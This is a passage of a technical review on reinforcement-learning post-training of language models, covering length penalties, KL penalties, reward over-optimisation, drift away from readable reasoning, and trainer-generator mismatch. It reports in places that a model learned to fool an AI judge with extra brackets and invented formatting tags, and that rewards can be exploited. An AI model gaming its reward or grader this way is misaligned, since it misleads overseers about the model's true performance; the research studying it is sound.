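Developers often penalise long answers so that reasoning uses less compute. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 reward designs by training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO, using groups of 16 answers and 1,200 steps. Every method that they classed as applying a continuous length penalty to wrong answers collapsed, and so did one run without such a penalty. The clearest comparison varied only the weight of the penalty on wrong answers and kept the brevity bonus for right answers the same. Each cell shows accuracy and average answer length in tokens. The starting model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

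| Penalty weight on wrong answers | Step 400 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 84.4% / 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 87.8% / 2,778 | 67.8% / 970 | 59.6% / 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 65.8% / 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 62.8% / 832 | 61.8% / 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% / 3,874 | 82.8% / 1,812 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

A length penalty with a weight of only 0.01 can matter because GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. When all 16 answers are wrong, only the length penalty distinguishes them, and the division cancels its weight, so 0.01 has the same effect as 0.3. The division also keeps every advantage in a group of 16 below about 3.9, although Lee and colleagues describe the advantages as divergent. The problem is that trivial differences in length produce full-sized updates.

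The same happens when all 16 answers are right, which is more common for a model this accurate. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, about 19% of groups contain only right answers, and the bonus for brevity is then the only signal. This pressure toward brevity was present in every run in the table, including the one that had no penalty on wrong answers and collapsed.

The penalty on wrong answers may be less important than Lee and colleagues conclude. Their explanation assumes a penalty on long wrong answers, but the formulas they print for these runs penalise short ones. Another method also collapsed, though it gives every wrong answer the same score. The clean comparison has only three runs with the penalty. All three collapsed, but if half of all runs collapsed without the penalty, that would happen by chance one time in eight.

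Their own method rewards brevity only in correct answers, measures it against a running average of answer length, and weakens the bonus when accuracy falls. It cut answer length by 62% while keeping accuracy at 88.4%.

Of the failures in this section, this one should be the easiest to reproduce in a game agent. Group-relative training already works on simulated robots. *GR2PO* (2026) trained Ant, Walker2d and Humanoid robots without a value network, using a version of the method that takes future rewards into account. In the classic control tasks tested in *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025), GRPO matched PPO only in short ones such as balancing a pole. A direct test would add a small penalty on episode length to a game that the agent can end early, and check whether the agent learns to quit before completing the task.

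### Whether these are new triggers for an old problem

One reply to this view is that only the triggers are new. Every RL policy generates its own training data, so an error that changes the data can produce more of the same error. In Xue and colleagues' runs, unlikely tokens led to still less likely ones. Dong and colleagues describe a loop in which biased weights widen the gap between the two programs, which biases the weights further. Similarly, a game agent whose policy deteriorates collects worse experience and may then learn from it.

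Self-generated data cannot fully explain collapse, because successful runs depend on it too. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a model on its own samples protected its old skills. Dong and colleagues report that neither returning to an earlier checkpoint nor changing the training batches prevented another collapse. Returning to a checkpoint discards the bad samples but leaves the flaw in the objective, so the same loop can start again.

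The reply is also little help in choosing a remedy. Hao and colleagues tried replacing one of every eight sampled answers with a correct one from outside, which should have weakened the loop, but the two models still finished at 1.5% and 0%. Alternating RL with separate supervised training worked much better, even though it used correct answers only for tasks on which every sampled attempt had failed.

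## How far a KL penalty holds a model near its starting point

Several of the collapses described above happened with a very weak KL penalty or none, so a stronger penalty might help prevent them. The optimum of the penalised objective shows how much protection each penalty strength would give if training reached it, but real runs may stop far short of that optimum or lose useful behaviour before they get there.

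### The optimum as a Bayesian update

For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles this constraint with a multiplier $\lambda$ and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

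Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives the optimum, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets KL-penalised training as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. A smaller $\beta$ makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. The paper also shows that maximising the KL-penalised objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the policy to this posterior.

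Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. If there is only one, the policy always gives that answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. The policy's range of answers narrows even though its reward is at its maximum.

### How β sets a threshold

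Suppose a group of unwanted answers has a combined reference probability $p$, and each earns $\Delta$ more reward than every other answer. At the optimum, their combined probability $p^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Let $p$ be one in a million and $\Delta$ be 1. At $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal policy gives the unwanted answers a total probability of about 0.015%. Halving $\beta$ to 0.1 raises that to about 2%, and halving it again to 0.05 raises it to about 99.8%.

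The probability passes 50% when $\beta$ is about $\Delta/\ln(1/p)$, or 0.072 in this example. It rises from 10% to 90% as $\beta$ falls from 0.086 to 0.062, so a developer who lowers $\beta$ slightly to speed up learning could cross the threshold without expecting a large change in behaviour. Making the answers a thousand times rarer lowers the threshold only to 0.048, because it depends on the logarithm of $p$. These values don't translate directly to GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group of answers.

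The direction of the divergence also matters. The usual penalty averages over the policy's own answers, so it heavily penalizes answers that the reference model almost never gives. The reverse penalty averages over the reference model's answers, so it mainly penalizes the policy for dropping answers that the reference model gave often, and does little to keep out new ones. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses the reverse penalty and shows that a finite ratio of $\Delta$ to $\beta$ still puts nearly all the probability on one strategy. In the example above, at $\beta = 0.1$, the unwanted answers would get about 90% of the probability under the reverse penalty, compared with 2% under the usual one.

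### What a finite run reaches

The optimum does not depend on whether training ever finds the unwanted answer. An answer with probability $p$ first appears after $1/p$ samples on average. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sampled about 5.3 million answers during training. In that many samples from its starting policy, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt would appear about five times. If the behaviour were possible on only one prompt in a thousand, it would probably never appear. Training on related answers can still make a behaviour more likely, even if it has never been sampled.

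Once learning starts, the change can be abrupt even at a fixed $\beta$. In a model with a single adjustable weight, exact gradients and a negligible penalty, the log-odds of the answer grow at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer. Going from one in a million to two in a million therefore takes about half the time needed to go from one in a million to 50%.

Training can also make a model less likely to give good answers that it gave at the start. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a task with one prompt where the starting model gives a best answer at least one time in six. They prove that the plain policy gradient drives the probability of that answer close to zero while the average reward keeps rising, because probability moves from poor answers to better ones that are still not the best.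 The learning signal for the best answer then nearly disappears, and the number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this failure. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the highest reward, and dropping an answer adds little to it. If the policy drops an answer that the starting model gives with probability one in six, and keeps the rest in proportion, the divergence is only 0.18, which at $\beta = 0.1$ is a penalty of 0.018 units of reward. The theorem uses exact gradients and a separate weight for each answer, so neither noise nor interference between answers causes the failure. But the task was built to produce the failure, and the theorem doesn't show how often language models face anything similar.

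Training may also fail to reach the optimum because no setting of the network's weights produces it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to valid answers, which keeps the variety among those answers. A network may be unable to represent that distribution but can easily learn to repeat one valid answer. A very small $\beta$ could then push training towards repetition, although this is a qualitative prediction.

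### Why a small average can hide a large change

Developers usually measure KL as an average over many prompts. Suppose the unwanted answer is possible on only one prompt in a thousand, and training raises its probability on that prompt from one in a million to nearly 1. The divergence on that prompt is about 13.8 nats, but it adds only 0.014 to the average. A harmless change in wording across all prompts could produce the same average.

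The penalty is equally strict whether the change affects a few prompts or many. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the objective separates into one problem per prompt, each with its own optimum. A rare prompt therefore crosses the threshold at the same $\beta$ as a common one with the same rewards and reference probabilities. In practice, interference from common prompts can also change behaviour on rare ones. *MMLA* (2026) adds that a KL limit measured on training data does not automatically control the model's behaviour, including its tool calls, in contexts it has not seen.

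Very large reward errors can have a similar effect within a single prompt. Suppose a faulty reward model gives a score of 1,000 to an answer that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, and scores everything else near zero. Raising that answer's probability to 1% increases the average reward by about 10, while the KL divergence is only 0.08. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, and concludes that KL regularisation does not solve the problem.

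The choice of reference model matters too. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a reference model that has learned to predict what a trusted agent would do. They prove that limiting KL divergence from this predictor does not reliably control an advanced RL agent, even if limiting divergence from the trusted agent itself would. Current systems are too weak to show exactly this failure, but the paper reports evidence from a fine-tuned language model that the problem may matter in practice.

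### Reward over-optimisation and the KL budget

The relationship between KL and reward was first measured carefully for learned reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Its preferences served to train smaller proxy models, and policies then trained against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the results for RL fitted

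$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further before its gold score declined. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

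With or without a KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the score level off sooner, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. They also note that a small but well-aimed change to the policy can greatly alter its behaviour within a small KL budget.

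In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. For a KL budget $K$ and $M$ comparisons, their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

A larger budget helps only until it reaches about $\log M$. Beyond that, the policy risks exploiting the proxy's errors. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, only roughly doubles $\log M$ and therefore the useful budget.

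Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted dependence on data explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. With noisy preferences and the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted slightly better than its square root, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They either picked the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers or reweighted those answers to approximate the KL-penalised optimum, and didn't train any policies. A policy trained by gradient updates could do worse at the same KL.

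### Training without the penalty

Whether the penalty is worth keeping depends heavily on how reliable the reward is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The reward for correctness came either from a fixed rule or from a small language model that judged answers with access to the right one. Gradient regularisation, their alternative to the KL penalty, discourages large gradients and uses no reference model. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

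| Reward | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, removing the penalty helped the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. Removing it may have been safe because updates on fresh samples already tend to keep a model near its starting point. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its accuracy without the penalty. The size of that loss is uncertain because the larger model's figures appear to come from single runs, but the smaller model also learned to fool the judge, using extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

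In another of their experiments, the penalty also helped when both runs used early stopping. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on general instructions beat the reference answers 52.8% of the time with the penalty and 44.2% without it. This differs from the 2022 result, perhaps because the models and training settings were different. Gradient regularisation did better than the penalty, at 59.2%, so staying close to the starting model is not the only way to limit reward hacking.

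### Replacing the reference model during a run

A fixed reference model can eventually limit useful learning. Liu and colleagues introduced reference resets in *ProRL* (2025) because the KL term can come to dominate the loss and slow the updates. A reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy, which returns the measured divergence to zero.

Resets also weaken the link to the original model. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after $i$ rounds is

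$$\pi_i(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of $\beta/i$. In the earlier example, one round at $\beta = 0.1$ leaves the unwanted answers at 2%. A reset followed by a second round at the same $\beta$ raises them to 99.8%. DeepSeek-R1's training used repeated resets, so its nominal coefficient is a poor measure of how far the policy could move from the starting model.

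Training results depend on the path to the optimum as well as the optimum itself. Resetting the reference model has the same optimum as keeping it fixed with a lower $\beta$, but when Ackermann and colleagues compared the two on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, no value of $\beta$ matched the results with resets. Resets raised the model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also helped two of the three other models tested and made almost no difference to the third.

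There are two explanations for the advantage. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradients shrank late in each round, while the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. They argue that resets lead the policy to flatter regions of the reward, where scores are more trustworthy. Huang and colleagues instead emphasise that a strong penalty makes each round an easy problem. They prove that resets stop the number of steps from growing exponentially, and that on most prompts the policy keeps giving the best answers at least half as often as the starting model did. Their full guarantee assumes frozen features and a reward linear in those features, and real language-model training does not satisfy these assumptions.

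Resets don't consistently help in practice either. On the general instructions, the 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 49.2% with resets and 52.8% with a fixed reference. Resets may help a policy escape a plateau, but they also let it keep moving towards outputs that exploit any flaw in the reward.

### Drift away from human language

A reward that checks only the final answer places no direct value on readable reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, an October paper, ask how far a model's language can move from human language under such a reward. They define drift as the average divergence from human writing to the model's output:

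$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $P_{\text{human}}$ covers both the reasoning and the answer. Drift becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything a human might write.

Under their first theorem, a model trained with RLVR can drift without limit. The proof mixes the starting policy with one that always writes the least human-like reasoning and then gives the right answer. As the second policy's share grows, reward never falls but drift grows without limit. Under the second theorem, drift in supervised training has a finite limit, because the loss covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Both theorems describe how far a sequence of checkpoints could drift if its reward never fell or its supervised loss never rose. They don't show that gradient updates would produce that much drift.

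The first theorem also leaves out the KL penalty, which does impose a limit at the optimum. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimum never divides any answer's reference probability by more than $e^{1/\beta}$, so

$$\text{LD}(\pi^*)\le \text{LD}(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{1}{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty allows at most 10 extra units of drift. At $\beta = 0.001$, it allows up to 1,000, which hardly restricts the model.

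The third theorem states that any limit on drift also limits the reward. For every limit, a looser one allows a higher expected reward. The theorems assume that every possible combination of reasoning and answer has some probability in human writing, however small. A perfect policy never gives a wrong answer, so its drift is infinite by definition.

This does not mean that better performance requires unreadable reasoning. Suppose humans answer a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes right and wrong solutions exactly as humans do but gives the wrong ones less often. If the model errs once in a thousand attempts, its drift is 0.37. If it errs once in a million, its drift is 1.06, and the extra reward is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Drift keeps growing as errors become rarer, although every solution remains readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that drift can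 come entirely from the answers and that they do not establish how much reward would be lost under a practical limit on drift. They reply that, on problems humans usually get wrong, a model that keeps human-like reasoning but gives right answers must be using the words differently. But such a model could instead be writing the rare correct human solutions more often.

Sullivan and Koller compare RLVR with supervised training on school mathematics, using three base models and five runs per method. Three other small models tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the problem. Sullivan and Koller treated reasoning as less legible when these models guessed less well. The last column gives the area between the two methods' legibility curves, which is negative when RLVR's reasoning was less legible.

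| Base model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after supervised training | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

The Qwen model could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer, whereas Llama and Gemma could solve very few. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a task is new to the model, so RL cannot simply strengthen existing behaviour. The Llama and Gemma runs were also harder for other runs of the same model to follow, which suggests that each run had drifted in a different direction.

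The pattern held among checkpoints with similar accuracy, so the better scores of supervised training do not explain it. But novelty varied only between three models, which also differed in ability. The supervised models learned from written solutions, which may have made their reasoning unusually easy to follow. Without the same legibility test on the untrained models, the results can't show how much of the difference came from RL making the language worse. No experiment tested the third theorem, though DeepSeek's finding that rewarding consistent language slightly reduced performance fits the idea that making reasoning more readable can reduce performance.

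## Stale samples and numerical mismatch as causes of collapse

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it does not correct a gradient computed on samples from a different policy. Because of policy lag and training-inference mismatch, language models rarely train on samples from exactly the current policy. Researchers have tested both problems by changing one thing at a time, so the evidence for them is stronger than for most other suspected causes of collapse.

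### Two programs and two versions of the weights

Developers usually generate answers with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. The generator produces one token at a time, while the trainer processes all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, so the two add up the same numbers in different orders. Because computers round after each addition, the order can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

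Policy lag comes from trying to keep expensive hardware busy. If the trainer waits for every answer in a batch, most processors sit idle until the longest answer is done. In agentic coding, one attempt may take minutes and another days. Many systems therefore let the generator keep producing answers while the trainer updates the weights, so the weights that produced an answer are out of date by the time it reaches the trainer.

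The logarithms of the two factors that Zheng and colleagues separated add up to the whole log-probability gap for a token. Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 50%, and the trainer gives it 49% with the same weights and 40% with its current weights. The mismatch is log(0.49/0.50), or −0.02, and the lag is log(0.40/0.49), or −0.20, so the whole gap is −0.22.

### Four failed runs and a suspect

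Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance drew wide attention to the mismatch in September 2025 with *When Speed Kills Stability*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO to reason with tools over several turns, using 1,024 answers per step. The four runs made either one or four updates per batch. All of them learned steadily for a while, but then their gradients exploded and the models collapsed, and the usual fixes did not help.

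The runs with one update per batch had no policy lag, so lag could not explain their failure. The numerical mismatch remained a possible cause, but not the only one. Xue and colleagues found that tool use can also destabilise training when unlikely tokens build up over several turns. Liu and colleagues later limited the report's claims to the runs that support them.

### Changing only the generator

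A direct test of numerical mismatch needs a generator that has none. Zhong, Ling and colleagues built one in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (May 2026). It uses the same model code as the trainer and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so its probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. They compared it with vLLM, keeping everything else the same.

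The ordinary numerical mismatch between the generator and the trainer is tiny on average, but for a few tokens their log-probabilities can differ by about 1. In one answer from Qwen3-8B, the generator continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer, using the same weights, assigned a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

The first test trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics. It used REINFORCE with a single update per batch and no clipping, so neither policy lag nor clipping could affect the result. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280 and then declined.

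| Generator | Training reward | Score on a 2024 mathematics competition |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, around step 280 | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| Matched generator, after training | 0.753 | 0.534 |

A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Removing the numerical mismatch prevented the collapse, which is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause one.

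The second test used GRPO on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with four updates per batch. GRPO needs each token's probability under the old policy, and developers can get it in two ways. The trainer can recompute it at the old weights, or it can use the value that the generator recorded. With the matched generator the two are identical, and reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, both choices failed:

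- With recomputed probabilities, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665.
- With recorded probabilities, reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there, without a comparable spike in the loss.

In the run with recomputed probabilities, estimates of the KL divergence between the new and old policies stayed close to normal for about 700 steps, even though reward was already falling. This is probably because the trainer computed both probabilities, so their ratio included the policy lag but not the numerical mismatch. With recorded probabilities, the ratio included the mismatch, and the KL estimates rose noticeably.

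Using recorded probabilities reveals the mismatch but does not remove it. The gradient still improves the trainer's version of the policy, while the generator's version writes the answers. Zhong and colleagues measured the effect over the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics. After the updates, 17.3% of tokens had become less likely in good answers or more likely in bad ones, compared with none when they used the matched generator.

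The GRPO result also held with other mathematics data, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and two more random seeds. The 30-billion-parameter comparison used no clipping and appears to rest on one run of each kind. All the tasks were mathematical, so there is no equally clean test for long tool use, where Liu and colleagues first saw the problem.

### How a small error accumulates

Supervised training tolerates data from a completely different model, so it is odd that RL should break over rounding errors. Marek and Ryabinin explain this by splitting the average update at each point in an answer into two terms:

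$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,\nabla\log\pi]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[\nabla\log\pi]+\text{Cov}_\mu(A,\nabla\log\pi)$$

The first term is zero when the generator and trainer agree. When they disagree and the expected advantage is positive, it pulls the trainer towards the generator, regardless of which tokens helped. The second term contains the useful signal about which tokens led to better answers.

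The trainer's drift toward the generator would be harmless if the generator were fixed, because the trainer would reach it and stop. But the generator receives the trainer's new weights and adds its own error again. Suppose it overstates the odds of one token by 4%, so that it gives 51% when the trainer gives 50%. If each round of training closed the gap completely, the trainer would reach 51% after one round and about 98% after 100 rounds, even though the token never affected the reward. Real updates close only a small part of the gap each round, so the drift is slower.

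Marek and Ryabinin tested the explanation by slightly altering the generator's weights while training Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, training was stable if the generator never changed. When the generator kept receiving new weights, the same reward gave the least stable training, and advantages centred on the group average, as in GRPO, gave the most stable. Centring weakens the pull but does not remove it, because an answer that has started well still has a positive expected advantage.

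The proposed fix, score centering, subtracts the first term. It worked better than importance weights on a 30-billion-parameter model when the generator was heavily quantised, meaning that it stored its numbers in far fewer bits. With mild quantisation, though, the same model trained stably for 800 steps with no correction. Zhong and colleagues saw a closely related model fail after 280 steps with ordinary vLLM. The two teams used different data and settings, so mismatch alone does not predict whether or when a run will fail within its planned length.

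### Why policy lag feeds on itself

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, an October 2026 study by Li, Zhou and Lan, separately measured the two parts of the gap, numerical mismatch and policy lag. They trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown for 40 steps. When the generator had current weights but used an 8-bit format, the numerical mismatch stayed near 0.02 per token. When it used the normal format but kept its initial weights throughout, the policy lag grew about a hundredfold.

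The gap between the trainer and the generator grows because old samples don't reflect the updates already made. Suppose training lowers a bad token's probability from 10% to 1%. In on-policy training, the token then appears a tenth as often, so the updates against it weaken. A stale generator still produces it 10% of the time, so the trainer keeps pushing its probability down at nearly full strength. This widens the gap and makes the next samples even less representative.

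Along one direction in the space of weights, the trainer's distance $d$ from the generator follows roughly

$$d_{k+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,d_k+\eta g$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the ordinary gradient and $\lambda$ measures how the stale samples bias the update. If $\lambda$ is negative, the distance feeds its own growth. With $\eta\lambda=-0.1$, an initial error becomes 6.7 times as large after 20 updates. Copying the new weights to the generator resets the distance to zero.

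Li, Zhou and Lan compared how far the weights moved under score centering, which leaves the loop in place, and under importance weighting, which weakens it. The difference grew faster than linearly with the learning rate times the number of steps, as such a loop would produce. A formula with a squared term explained 98.7% of the variation, compared with 90% for a straight line.

Importance weighting multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the trainer to its probability under the generator. The bad token above would get a weight of 0.1, which corrects for the generator producing it ten times as often as the trainer would. The table shows accuracy on test puzzles for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with on-policy training.

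| Correction | 8-bit generator | Stale generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering was enough to handle the numerical mismatch but not the stale samples. Even the combination lost much of the possible gain when the generator was stale.

### When importance weights stop working

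Importance weights become unreliable when a few samples receive most of the weight. Effective sample size measures how far this has gone. If the weights $w$ average 1, the effective share of the batch is

$$\frac{1}{\text{mean}(w^2)}$$

If ten tokens all have a weight of 1, their share is 1. If nine have a weight of 0.5 and the tenth has 5.5, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is 3.25, so the share falls to 1/3.25, or 0.31. The ten tokens then count as about three equally weighted ones. Capping the large weight at 2 makes the gradient less noisy, but the bias returns because that token counts for much less than it should.

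When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with a stale generator, the effective sample size fell below half at step 11. At the same step, the model's divergence from on-policy training first exceeded the normal difference between two on-policy runs. By step 30, it was 152 times that difference. Accuracy fell from 33.4% to 0.5%, while on-policy training reached 57.6%.

The matching dates are only a correlation, but Li, Zhou and Lan also tested an intervention. When they copied the current weights to the generator each time the effective sample size fell below half, importance weighting ended at 36.6% accuracy on average, although one of three runs still collapsed. Their method combines this resynchronisation with clipping for the lag and centering for the mismatch. It reached 51.9% and needed only one copy per run. Without that copy, two of its three runs ended below their starting accuracy. The models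 in those runs had shifted towards tokens that the stale generator almost never produced, and reweighting cannot correct for missing samples.

The threshold of one half may not hold for other models. On Qwen3-8B with a stale generator, ordinary importance weights reached 51.0%, slightly more than the new method's 49.6%. The experiments were also short, and the staleness was extreme because the generator received no new weights in 40 steps. In a more realistic test, the generator for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was at most four versions behind. Uncorrected training still ended at zero accuracy, but importance weights reached 52.9% and the new method 55.9%, close to the 56.8% of on-policy training. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

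Longer runs support the idea that lag can cause collapse. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and varied only the learning rate and the number of updates between copies of the weights to the generator. The highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to that number. Copying the weights every 32 updates instead of every 8 would therefore cut the highest stable rate to about a quarter. These runs used ordinary GRPO with clipping, which did not prevent collapse.

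### Higher precision

Some remedies remove the mismatch, some correct for it and others slow its effects. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the mismatch to bfloat16, the usual number format. The next number after 1 that bfloat16 can represent is about 1.0078. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision, so its next number is about 1.0010. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

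They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. In bfloat16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another before collapsing. In FP16, a simple policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%. FP16 also improved the training of a 14-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

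The main objection comes from *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which an FP16 run collapsed much like the bfloat16 run. FP16 reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it, and it doesn't reduce policy lag. It also covers a narrower range of numbers than bfloat16, which could cause overflows in very large models.

Agreement between the trainer and the generator may matter more than the precision of either one. *Defeating the trainer-generator* reports that its runs failed to converge exactly when training and generation used different effective precisions. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that an 8-bit generator and a bfloat16 trainer disagree more as mixture-of-experts models get larger, and that training is more stable when both use 8 bits. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a bit-for-bit match between the two programs on Qwen3-1.7B. But agreement can't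 be the whole explanation, because Qi and colleagues also stabilised a bfloat16 trainer by giving only the generator 32-bit precision. This made generation nearly three times slower.

### A lower learning rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that mismatch is an optimisation problem as well as a rounding problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with one update per batch, so there was no policy lag. The mismatch surged around step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low. Ordinary rounding noise should not depend on the learning rate, so they suspect that training moves the weights into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects.

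This surge does not necessarily contradict the roughly constant mismatch in the October study. Li, Zhou and Lan stopped after 40 steps and deliberately measured runs that had not yet collapsed, while the surge came much later. Mismatch can grow as training goes wrong and still help to cause a collapse, since Zhong and colleagues prevented collapse by removing the mismatch.

Zhang and colleagues start at the normal learning rate, since a very low rate throughout would slow early progress, and then halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of the starting value. They time the halvings by when answers suddenly become about three times as long, which happened near step 110 on the 4-billion-parameter model. Halving every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, while halving every 250 only delayed the collapse.

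In general, lowering the learning rate may only delay collapse. Song and colleagues found that, among runs that collapsed, the time to collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate. If a run fails at step 500, halving its learning rate may prevent the failure or may move it to step 1,000, and a developer who stops at step 800 could not tell which.

*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, June 2026) tested learning-rate decay with an 8-bit generator on two Qwen3 models. Decay gave better peak scores than plain GRPO, but performance later deteriorated. The paper's alternative method copies each update to the generator, then undoes it if the trainer's gains seem unlikely to appear in the generator's answers. This kept training stable while rejecting 53.5% of updates. Rejecting 67% at random still ended in collapse, so making fewer updates was not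 enough to prevent it.

### Correcting the samples

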